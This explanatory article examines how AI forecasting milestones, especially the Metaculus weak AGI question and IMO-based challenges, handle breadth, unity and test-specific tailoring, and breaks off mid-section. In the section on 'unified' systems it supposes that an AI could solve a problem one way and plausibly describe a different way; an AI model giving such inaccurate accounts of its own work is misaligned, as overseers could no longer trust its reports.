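# Specialized systems and single general models in AI milestone criteria

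## What it means to ask for one general system

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often use milestones, such as winning a gold medal in a mathematics contest, passing an exam or winning a game. Some milestones accept any system that achieves the result, including one built only for that task. Others require a single general system, meaning one that can also do many unrelated things. The same result can therefore meet the first kind of milestone without meeting the second.

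Suppose that two AI systems solve the same set of olympiad geometry problems. One is a specialized solver that can only work on problems written in a special notation for points, lines and circles. The other is a chatbot that reads the problems in plain English and also helps people with tax forms. Both have reached the milestone "AI solves olympiad geometry", and the solver meets it better if it is faster or more reliable. But the chatbot's result is much stronger evidence of "general AI", because the same system can also do an unrelated task. The solver's success suggests that the right sort of search can solve olympiad geometry problems, but almost nothing about whether AI can help with tax forms.

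Solvers of this type exist, and AlphaGeometry is the best known. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computer-checked mathematics, classifies them separately and notes that they work in restricted geometric languages. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) points out that such designs may need substantial modification to work even in other areas of mathematics.

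The chatbot's proofs do bear on general AI, but how much depends on how the chatbot was trained, which the proofs don't show. If the company trained it on forty thousand geometry problems, the proofs are weaker evidence of how it would handle a subject it hadn't been trained on.

### Breadth, unity and absence of tailoring

The phrase "one general system" combines three conditions. The system must do many kinds of task (breadth), the same system must do them all (unity), and nobody may have trained or equipped it for the test in question (absence of tailoring). One can imagine a system that meets some of these conditions but not others. They are easy to treat as one property because a familiar chatbot meets all three, at least roughly.

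A firm could sell an app with thirty buttons. Each button runs a separate program that the firm's engineers built for one of the thirty tasks in a published test. The app has breadth, but each program in it is tailored to one task and does only that task.

A laboratory could train one neural network from scratch on school algebra, a single video game and riddles about pronouns because a milestone lists exactly those tasks. The network could pass all three tests and be useless for a fourth. It would be a single system, but a very narrow one, heavily tailored to the milestone.

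Programs can also be untailored to a test without forming one general system. For example, a test might have two parts: naming the language of a text and sorting school essays by the writer's age. A file-compression program can do the first, since two texts in the same language compress better together than two texts in different languages. A spell-checker can do the second fairly well by counting mistakes. Nobody built either program for the test, but they are two separate programs, and both are very narrow.

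Arguments arise over systems that meet two of the three conditions but fail the third. A chatbot whose developers train it specifically for the test has breadth and unity but is tailored. A chat service that routes each request to one of five models without telling the user, where none of the models was trained for the test, has breadth and no tailoring. Whether it has unity depends on whether a judge counts the service or each model as the system.

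A system's breadth is a matter of degree, and it depends on how well the system must perform. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Morris and colleagues, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A program that writes clumsy verse in forty languages would therefore count as broad only if the target were low. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the framework's targets as rising from the 50th percentile of skilled adults through the 90th and 99th to better than every human. For breadth, however, the framework has only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-value scale and proposed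 five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are, with the top level covering all human cognitive tasks.

Specialists disagree about where existing systems fall on the Morris framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that AI systems of around 2024 reach "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the framework's creators placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. Given this disagreement over a published scale, the word "general" alone will not settle a bet about an AI milestone.

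"General-purpose" is also used inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function or domain. The same report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Ju and Dong count language models that specialise in mathematics as general-purpose because they work across the subject. For judging milestones, it works better to reserve the term for models trained to handle many unrelated kinds of task, which are usually large language models. The opposite is a purpose-built, or narrow, system, whose makers shaped the design, the training data or the tools for one task or one family of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical sign of narrowness, which is that a human typically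 has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after even a small change in context or specification.

What counts as one system is hard to define. *Dictionary v0.3.0*, an open-source glossary for AI forecasting, describes a self-driving car both as one system and as a combination of narrow parts. It defines a system as a single set of existing programs, plus the devices and hardware needed to run it, that accomplishes a given task. Under that entry, the car counts as one system together with all the remote computers and data it depends on. Another entry covers compositions of narrow parts that jointly do a task at human level although no part could do it alone, and its example is a self-driving car with one module to plan routes, one to model the surroundings and one to drive.

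Counting parts does not help much either. The glossary divides AlphaZero, a program for board games, into two modules, a neural network and a search procedure, yet few would deny that it is one system. It is probably more useful to check whether the parts work together on every task or each handle a separate one. AlphaZero's network and search work together on every move, while the programs behind the thirty buttons never do. A milestone has a single-system requirement when the same AI system must meet every criterion, and whoever judges such a milestone will need some check of this kind.

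Concern about tailoring goes back to François Chollet. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes his 2019 argument, benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence, and a developer with enough training data can give a system skill without any general ability to reason. A high score still has some value, but it cannot by itself show whether the system worked the problems out or was trained in that skill beforehand. A milestone that rules out tailoring can workably exclude task-specific training, meaning training that developers add to improve performance on the kind of task the milestone tests. It cannot require that the system has never encountered anything like the test, since any model that learned from a large share of the internet has encountered school mathematics.

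### Forecasting questions and resolution criteria

These distinctions matter when someone has to rule on a result. Metaculus is an online platform where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored for accuracy once the outcome is known. Most of its questions take forms such as "Will X happen by this date?" or "When will X occur?". Each has resolution criteria, which are written conditions for when and how to settle the question. Only the platform's administrators can apply them. They can resolve the question as yes, no, a date or a number, declare it ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

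Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can, to be fair to forecasters. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one will probably score poorly through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* therefore tell question writers to define their terms, deal with plausible edge cases in advance and make the title match the criteria. They also recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively if the criteria came true. "Will a general AI solve olympiad geometry?" fails this test. Even after seeing a chatbot write a flawless proof, the clairvoyant would need to know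 what "general" means and whether months of training on geometry problems would disqualify the chatbot.

A precisely worded question can still resolve in a way that misses its point. *Best practices for question writing*, a companion page to the forecasting glossary, warns of these "spurious resolutions", edge cases that satisfy only the text. In one of its examples, a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab resolves as yes because the US government takes over Ford to rescue car manufacturing, and Ford has a self-driving research division. Similarly, the network that learned only algebra, one game and pronoun riddles would spuriously resolve a question about general AI if the question listed those tests and didn't rule out tailoring. Metaculus's weak AGI question, on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known, carries this risk because it relies on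 a short list of tests and a single-system requirement.

### Models, training and equipment

A judge applying a single-system requirement has to know what can change inside an AI system while its name stays the same. The model is the part that learns. In modern AI it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is one saved version of them. Any further training produces a different checkpoint, even if the company sells both under the same name.

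Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as mathematics problems paired with step-by-step solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use both methods to make chatbots more helpful in general, but either method tailors the model to a task when the examples or scores come from the kind of task being tested.

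Developers can also improve a system without changing its weights. A tool is something outside the model that it can use while it works, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. A scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the software around the model that prompts it repeatedly, checks its output or gives it tools. *SIA* (2026) describes an AI system that improves itself, and writes the model as π, its weights as θ and the scaffold as A. A harness update replaces A with a new version and leaves θ fixed, while a training step uses reinforcement learning to change θ and produces a new checkpoint.

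On that picture a working system is a pair, (θ, A), and the number of systems can depend on whether unity applies to θ or to the pair. Suppose a chatbot answers history questions on its own and geometry questions inside a scaffold written for geometry. A judge would count one system by comparing weights, but two by comparing pairs. Jiang and colleagues lean towards the fuller description, at least for research mathematics, where they argue that evaluators should assess the whole versioned workflow, including the model and tool configuration and any human intervention. They also observe that reported scores on mathematical tasks depend on the prompt, the tools and the computing budget as well as the model.

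Lean is a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Ju and Dong, its shared library held more than 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions in December 2025. A proof that passes Lean's check follows from the stated axioms and definitions. But as Jiang and colleagues stress, the check does not establish that the formal statement matches the problem the examiners posed, so somebody has to translate the problem faithfully first. Whether a person or the AI does the translating is part of how the system is equipped.

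### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Many of the disputed results come from one exam, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959. Countries send up to six contestants each. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and call for complete proofs, not just answers. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit a three-problem paper on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours for each. Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, with credit for partial progress, so a perfect score is 42. Each team's leaders must agree its scores with an international group of markers provided by the host country.

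Under the rules of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants work independently with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring in books, calculators or computers. The problems should be new and not have appeared in any other competition. Contestants may train beforehand, and medalists have generally done so for years. A forecaster who writes "wins gold at the IMO" into a question about AI must decide which of these rules apply to a machine.

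The word "gold" also needs care because the medal has no fixed pass mark. The jury of team leaders awards the medals after the contest, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, and normally to no more than half of the contestants. The cutoffs vary with the difficulty of the paper. The IMO's *Results* show that gold required 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and all 42 in 1987. In 2026 the cutoff was 29 again, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). A score of 29 therefore earned gold in 2024 and 2026 but silver in 2025. Five complete solutions, or 35 points, would have earned gold at every IMO since 1996. Four would have been enough only twice in the ten contests from 2017 to 2026.

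The same arithmetic applies to the geometry solver. If two of the six problems are geometry and it solves both perfectly, it scores 14 points, which would have earned a medal in only one of those ten contests, a bronze in 2021. An IMO gold therefore requires breadth, but only across four branches of school mathematics, so a machine could win one and still be unable to do other tasks, such as helping with a tax form.

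## Deciding whether a milestone should require generality

Whether a milestone should require generality depends on what the forecaster wants to learn from it. Some forecasters want to know whether machines can do a task at all. Professional film subtitlers, for example, need to know when software will write subtitles as well as they do, whether or not it can also play chess. Any machine should count for them, and requiring a single general system could only delay the milestone. Other forecasters want to know whether broad ability has arrived. A ministry that plans to retrain the subtitlers would like to know whether AI will soon do their new jobs too, including jobs that nobody has yet built software for, and a good subtitling program is poor evidence about that.

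### Criteria that accept any machine

Several well-known criteria accept purpose-built systems, including one that sounds as if it were about general AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts. They asked many of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, which they defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. The wording goes back to a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The definition covers every task, but it refers to "machines" in the plural and does not require one machine to do everything, so a collection of purpose-built systems with one task each would qualify.

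The survey's parallel definition, "full automation of labor", is more explicit. It requires only that, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. A lab could meet that condition with a robot that only folds laundry.

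The goal of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest that Lean researchers proposed, is to "build an AI that can win a gold medal in the competition". The AI receives each problem in Lean and must answer with a proof that Lean can check within ten minutes. It has the same time per paper as the students and unlimited computing power, but it has no internet access and cannot earn partial credit. Its developers must release it as open-source software before the contest begins. A program that can only prove olympiad theorems in Lean could win, and the rules favour such a program because the problems are already translated into Lean.

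The challenge's rules also exclude some much broader systems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score for a language model. In *gdm claims gold medal*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Thaman (2025) pointed out that the model was proprietary and had not used Lean. Another participant suggested relaxing both rules, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the challenge was always meant to demand theorem provers and open-source methods. Strict criteria therefore do not necessarily require generality, since a narrow Lean program could have met the challenge even though a language model with the same medal score did not.

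The AIMO Prize is closer to an ordinary exam. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, its $5 million grand prize goes to the "first publicly-shared AI model" to perform at gold-medal standard in an approved competition. AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* adds that models must take the problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read and grade. The format rule would exclude a solver that needs special geometric notation, and the word "model" might exclude a bundle of separate programs. Neither excludes a specialized model, such as a language model trained on little besides mathematics.

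The organisers are paying people to tailor models. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) reports that the competition drew over 4,000 teams and awarded over $2.5 million in 2026. The AIMO Prize required winning teams in its first round, in 2024, to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters, which at least lets outsiders see how much of a winner's skill came from training for the contest.

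The last example is a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. There was later some confusion about the bet's deadline. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano hoped to settle it on the wording "An AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold", which doesn't restrict the kind of AI.

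A former IMO silver medallist commented on Christiano's post that existing algebra software could probably solve most IMO geometry problems once somebody had translated them, and that mechanical methods can also solve certain equations and inequalities. In 2015 the five easiest problems included two such geometry problems and two suitable equations, so a dedicated program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano agreed that a machine might win gold this way in a year like 2015. He had already partly allowed for this, since he gave only a 4% chance to the separate prediction that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

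Yet he also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That increase seems reasonable if the winning machine reasons through six unfamiliar problems, but far too large if it relies on a collection of algebra tricks. Either would satisfy the bet's wording. The difference didn't matter in the end, because language models reached gold-medal scores in 2025 and Christiano confirmed the outcome. But a forecaster who plans to revise their views on AI in general based on a result should check before the bet starts whether the easiest way to win would justify the revision.

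### The case for requiring generality

Chess is the usual warning against milestones that don't require generality. People long regarded it as a test of intellect, but computers turned out to be able to play it mostly by brute-force search. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules, whereas IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. Similarly, AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that it is only "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in the "Levels of AGI" framework.

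Chollet argued in 2019 that developers can increase a system's skill at a task by adding training data, which explains why such victories are so uninformative. They can also do so by building in human knowledge about the task, such as an equation solver inside an olympiad program. Both methods raise the score without making the system any better at learning something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at novel tasks, according to the summary in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026).

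A good reply to the chess example is that a narrow victory can be strong evidence about a method even when it is weak evidence about the system. AlphaGo could only play Go, but it showed how much neural networks and reinforcement learning could achieve, and developers later used both to build chatbots. A forecaster who ignored Go as "merely narrow" would have missed this evidence. But forecasters can learn about a method from a victory only if they know how the system won, and most milestones record only the result.

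Chollet's argument also supports a single-system requirement less than people sometimes think. He objects to tailoring, which such a requirement doesn't prevent, as the network trained only on algebra, one video game and pronoun riddles illustrates. A test whose contents the developers don't know would help. Metaculus once considered running a yearly benchmark with new, unannounced tasks each time, because developers can optimise directly for a fixed benchmark. The test series that grew out of Chollet's work now does something similar. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar, video-game-like environments, some of them hidden, in which an AI has to work out the goal.

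This makes it hard to write a question years ahead, because the resolution criteria have to describe a test that nobody may see yet. One solution is to name a process for setting problems instead of the problems themselves, such as the IMO, which has six new problems each July. New problems prevent memorisation, but they don't stop a developer from training a system on thousands of old olympiad problems, which is what a ban on task-specific training is meant to prevent.

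### The case against requiring it

The main argument against requiring generality comes from K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report on what he called "comprehensive AI services". Companies build AI to provide particular services, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Drexler argued that they can also automate the tasks involved in developing AI, like gathering data and testing designs, so that anyone who needs a new service can get one quickly. Eventually, the services together could do almost anything people want done, even though no single system could.

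If Drexler is right, a question that requires one general system could stay open while AI transforms the economy. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) allow for this possibility in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They call AI transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, whether through one broad system or many narrow ones.

A collection is limited to the tasks for which somebody has ordered a service. The ministry in the opening example wants to know about jobs that don't exist yet, and it can't learn about those from a catalogue of today's services. Drexler would answer that the collection can produce the missing service when the job appears. The strength of that answer depends largely on how long this takes and how many people it needs. If a new service takes a team of engineers six months, the collection is effectively a large but fixed set of tools.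 If it takes ten minutes and no engineers, the collection can adapt to new work about as well as a general system could, and there is little reason for the milestone to require a single system.

A forecaster who cares about AI's effects should probably ask about them directly, for example by asking what share of paid tasks AI can do, and count both specialized and general systems. Large effects don't prove that a system is general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining artificial general intelligence as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper rejects this sort of definition because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also make billions.

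In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of three AI conferences, 164 of whom completed the survey. They asked when AI systems would "collectively" be able to do 90% of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. They also asked when a broadly capable system, defined as a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks, would be able to do the same. The median answers for a 50% chance were 25 years for the collection and 32.5 years for the single system. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years. Perhaps respondents thought that the last few tasks would need a general system anyway, or perhaps they were very unsure and chose a round number.

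A gap of seven and a half years is also small compared with the gap that wording alone can produce. Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation of labor only by 2116, and they don't know why, since the two definitions describe nearly the same thing and both accept any machine. The design that Gruetzemacher and colleagues used is still worth copying. If a question writer publishes two questions with identical tests and dates, but only one requires a single system, the difference between the forecasts shows how much people think that requirement matters.

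### Definitions of generality that a question could borrow

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, so a game of chess is one. Their formula for the "universal intelligence" of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

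Deep Blue scores poorly under this formula because it earns a high reward in only one environment, and the rules of chess make that environment fairly complex. Legg and Hutter argue that it would lose to a very crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one. That program would play terrible chess but learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

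The same π appears in every term of the formula, so two agents can't pool their scores. But Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings, so a developer could wrap two programs in a third that chooses between them and call the result π. The formula is much better at preventing tailoring, since nobody can prepare separately for infinitely many environments. However, nobody can calculate K exactly, so a question that used the formula could never resolve without an argument about approximations.

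"Levels of AGI" is easier to apply. Its narrow column covers a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", in the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. The general column covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The phrase "or set of tasks" is important for question writers because a system could pass every test on a fixed list and still count as narrow, if it can do nothing else. To count as general, it would also have to learn skills that aren't on the list.

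The framework assumes a single system, because its definition of generality refers to "an AI system", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. That wording doesn't settle what counts as one system. Morris and colleagues are more interested in what a system can do than in how it does it, according to *Defining AI Agents*, so they would have little reason to reject a bundle of programs that worked well enough. The lack of an agreed set of tests is a practical problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the framework, acknowledges that existing benchmarks don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or allow robust comparisons with people.

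Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains based on a leading theory of human intelligence, such as general knowledge, working memory and speed, and each domain counts for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from recent experience.

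"A Definition of AGI" scores one named system at a time, so GPT-5's mathematics score can't be combined with another system's memory score. However, it tests GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, so it apparently counts such a service as one system. It is stricter about external tools. It describes a chatbot that searches documents because it can't remember facts reliably as an example of a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area hides a missing ability in another. To catch companies that train on the test, it recommends rephrasing the questions or using similar ones.

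A question writer who borrows this definition still has to decide what to do with the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being good enough in every domain, which an ordinary average doesn't capture. One alternative is a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With this method, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total from 57% to zero. The theory of human intelligence doesn't determine which method is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that anyone who uses such a test should disclose their weighting and pass marks.

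This definition is probably the most useful of the three for forecasting, because people can give the tests by hand and a clairvoyant could check a condition such as a score of 95% with at least 8 points in each domain. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different scores, so the forecasting question should name the grader.

### How the requirement changes the probability

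Requiring a single system to do every task can make a milestone much less likely. Suppose, using made-up numbers, a question lists four tasks, and for each task there is a 90% chance that some AI system will do it by a given date.

The chance that all four tasks get done depends on how they are correlated. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 90%. If they are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It is lowest, at 60%, if no two tasks ever fail together, because the four 10% chances of failure then add up to 40%.

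Suppose that if all four tasks get done, there is a 60% chance that someone also demonstrates one system doing all four by the same date. That multiplies each figure by 0.6.

| How the tasks are correlated | All four done, by any systems | All four shown on one system |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed or fail together | 90% | 54% |
| Independent | 66% | 39% |
| Never fail together | 60% | 36% |

A forecaster who gives each of four tasks a 90% chance and then answers "about 90%" for the whole milestone could be far too confident, even if each separate forecast is right.

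The 60% has to account for whether one system can do all four tasks, whether somebody tests it on all four, and whether they publish the results. A company may see no reason to run an old reading test that its model could easily pass. Yudkowsky made a related complaint about the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop a prediction from counting as true even though the technical capability existed.

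The single-system date cannot be earlier than the date of the last separate success if both use the same tests and rules. If AI systems first do the four tasks in 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028, no single system could have done all four in 2027, because no system had yet done the fourth task. The two dates are equal when the first system to do the last task can already do the other three.

Forecasts don't always follow this order. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the mean forecast for 90% of tasks was about 65 years for AI systems collectively and 61 years for a single system. The single system can't get there first if it counts as one of the AI systems. A few extremely distant forecasts probably explain the result. The analysis included forecasts of up to 5,000 years but excluded people who thought the event would never happen. Slightly more people thought that about the single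 system. The medians, which extreme answers hardly affect, are in the right order.

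## How the Metaculus questions word the requirement

The best-known questions with a single-system requirement are Metaculus's two questions about AGI. The weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), has been open since January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. Its author, whose username is Anthony, has a role in settling disputes about it.

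Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an older version of the full text. It defines an AI system as "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- pass, reliably, the kind of Turing test that the Loebner Silver Prize requires
- score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge
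- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

"Single" means that the same system must take all four tests. "Software system" is broader than "model", so it apparently covers the scaffold as well as the weights. "Unified" is harder to interpret, and the text defines it separately.

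### The four tests

In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, its annual medal went to the program that judges found hardest to distinguish from a human, and the rules controlled typing speeds so that programs wouldn't give themselves away by typing too fast. Nobody ever won the silver prize, which was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in written conversation.

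The test was hard because judges could eventually raise any subject. Programs coped by steering the conversation. The 1997 winner had strong opinions about a couple whom Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before, and the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Shieber (1994) had already argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. One problem with using such a contest to test for general AI is that a persona can excuse ignorance, since judges would not expect a marooned teenager to know much about subjects such as tax forms.

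The Turing test also requires some tailoring in practice. Ordinary chatbots tell people that they are AI and refuse certain requests, so somebody has to instruct or train a chatbot to pose as a human. A commenter on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, noted that a very capable system might still be unconvincing in that role. A question that banned all tailoring would therefore make its own Turing test very hard to pass.

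Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, usually written in pairs. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder. With "short" instead of "long", "it" is the van. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a computer seems to need some knowledge of ladders and vans. In the first official contest, in 2016, a program needed 90% to win $25,000, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that computers were still some way below that score.

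According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 examples scored 57.1% in 2018, and a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1% in 2019. That was before the weak AGI question opened, which is probably why the question requires a "robust version" such as WinoGrande, a much larger set from which researchers had removed sentences whose wording gave away the answer.

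Some researchers had expected the challenge to be solved this way. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that Ed Hovy suggested in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. A graduate student later built the first system to come close to human performance. In 2015 Dan Weld argued that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress. The survey concludes that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

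The SAT is an American college entrance exam. Its mathematics section has a maximum score of 800, and a score of 600 was at the 75th percentile in 2016. The section was hard for AI in 2020 because language models then often failed at simple multi-step arithmetic and couldn't see diagrams.

The older text also requires the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams, although the system can train on any amount of other mathematics that is "arguably distinct from SAT exams". Forecasters still cited this limit in 2024, but later versions of the text lack it.

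There is a good practical case for dropping the limit, because AI companies seldom publish their training data and outsiders could hardly check whether a model complied. One commenter on Manifold guessed that all current language models had seen SAT questions, and that nobody would exclude the questions from training just to satisfy Metaculus. But without the limit, a model that has memorised every SAT exam from 2015 to 2020 can pass. The change also made the question easier while it was still open, so a forecaster who chose a late date because of the limit and never updated it now has a forecast on a different question.

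*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player guides an explorer through an underground temple. The player scores nothing until the explorer has climbed down ladders, jumped over a rolling skull and reached a key. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so reinforcement learning has almost no successful attempts to learn from. The 100-hour limit makes the task harder. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, whereas researchers often train programs on an Atari game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours.

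The *Montezuma's Revenge* test is the only one of the four that requires the system to learn something from limited experience, which makes it the closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence. But developers could train a system on many similar games before using the 100 hours on *Montezuma's Revenge* itself. A language model may also have been trained on a guide to the game's rooms, and the Metaculus question has no rule about this.

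### What "unified" rules out

The questions call a system "unified" if its parts are connected well enough for it to discuss its own work. For instance, it might explain how it solved a Winograd schema or an SAT problem, or describe its progress and name the objects it sees while it plays the video game. The purpose of the rule is to require "a single system applicable to many problems" rather than one "cobbled together" from parts that each specialize in tasks such as these four tests.

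The rule clearly excludes the app with thirty buttons and any similar bundle with one program per test. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized the rule as a ban on four ad hoc AIs cobbled together. Having several parts doesn't disqualify a system. A chatbot might use one component to process images and another to produce text, but neither is specialized to a single test, and both could help with the SAT and the video game.

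The practical sign is less reliable than the statement of purpose. A developer could connect a chatbot to a separate program that can only play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The chatbot could watch the screen and correctly report that the explorer has just picked up a key. The combination would then be able to identify objects and report its progress during play, even though the chatbot has no influence on the program that plays. To reject it, a judge would have to know how the developer built it and apply the words about specialized sub-systems.

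The explanations may not need to be accurate either, since the text says the rule isn't really meant to require "introspection" as an extra ability. A system could presumably solve an SAT problem one way, plausibly describe a different way, and still count as unified. That is reasonable if the only aim is to detect bundles, but it makes the explanations weak evidence of how the system works.

Forecasters have noticed how much the word "unified" affects whether a system qualifies. One Manifold user bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement. Another called unification "somewhat subjective".

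### What the wording leaves open

The question has no general ban on task-specific training. The old limit on SAT exams and the 100-hour limit on the game each restrict preparation for one test, and a developer may fine-tune a model on Winograd schemas without limit. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who quotes the question in his notes, seems to read it this way. He was fairly confident that a "specially fine-tuned version" of GPT-4 could pass the first three tests, but he was unsure whether GPT-4 could respond fast enough to play the game in real time. Speed may matter less than he feared, since the text allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, and a judge could accept a game that pauses while the model generates its response.

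A developer might instead fine-tune four copies of one model, one for each test. A judge could fairly describe the four resulting checkpoints as the cobbled-together set that the rule excludes, since each would be specialized to one test. But the text doesn't mention weights or checkpoints, so the developer could argue that all four belong to one software system.

Ordinary updates raise a similar problem. Suppose a company's chatbot passes the SAT test in March, and an updated version with the same name explores the last room of the temple in June. The word "single" suggests that one version should pass all four tests, but the text has no rule about versions and doesn't require the tests to take place on the same day.

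The questions also barely address tools. The system must take the SAT from "just images of the exam pages" and play the game with "just visual inputs and standard controls", so it can't read the game's memory directly. These phrases restrict what the system receives and how it plays, but they don't stop it from using a calculator or writing code during the exam. Since 2016, students had taken one part of the mathematics section without a calculator, but the question doesn't apply this rule to AI.

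### Would one network trained on all four tests count?

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person cited the Metaculus forecasts as evidence that AGI might come soon. A critic replied that most of the tests are narrow and that passing them wouldn't show that a system was good at anything else.

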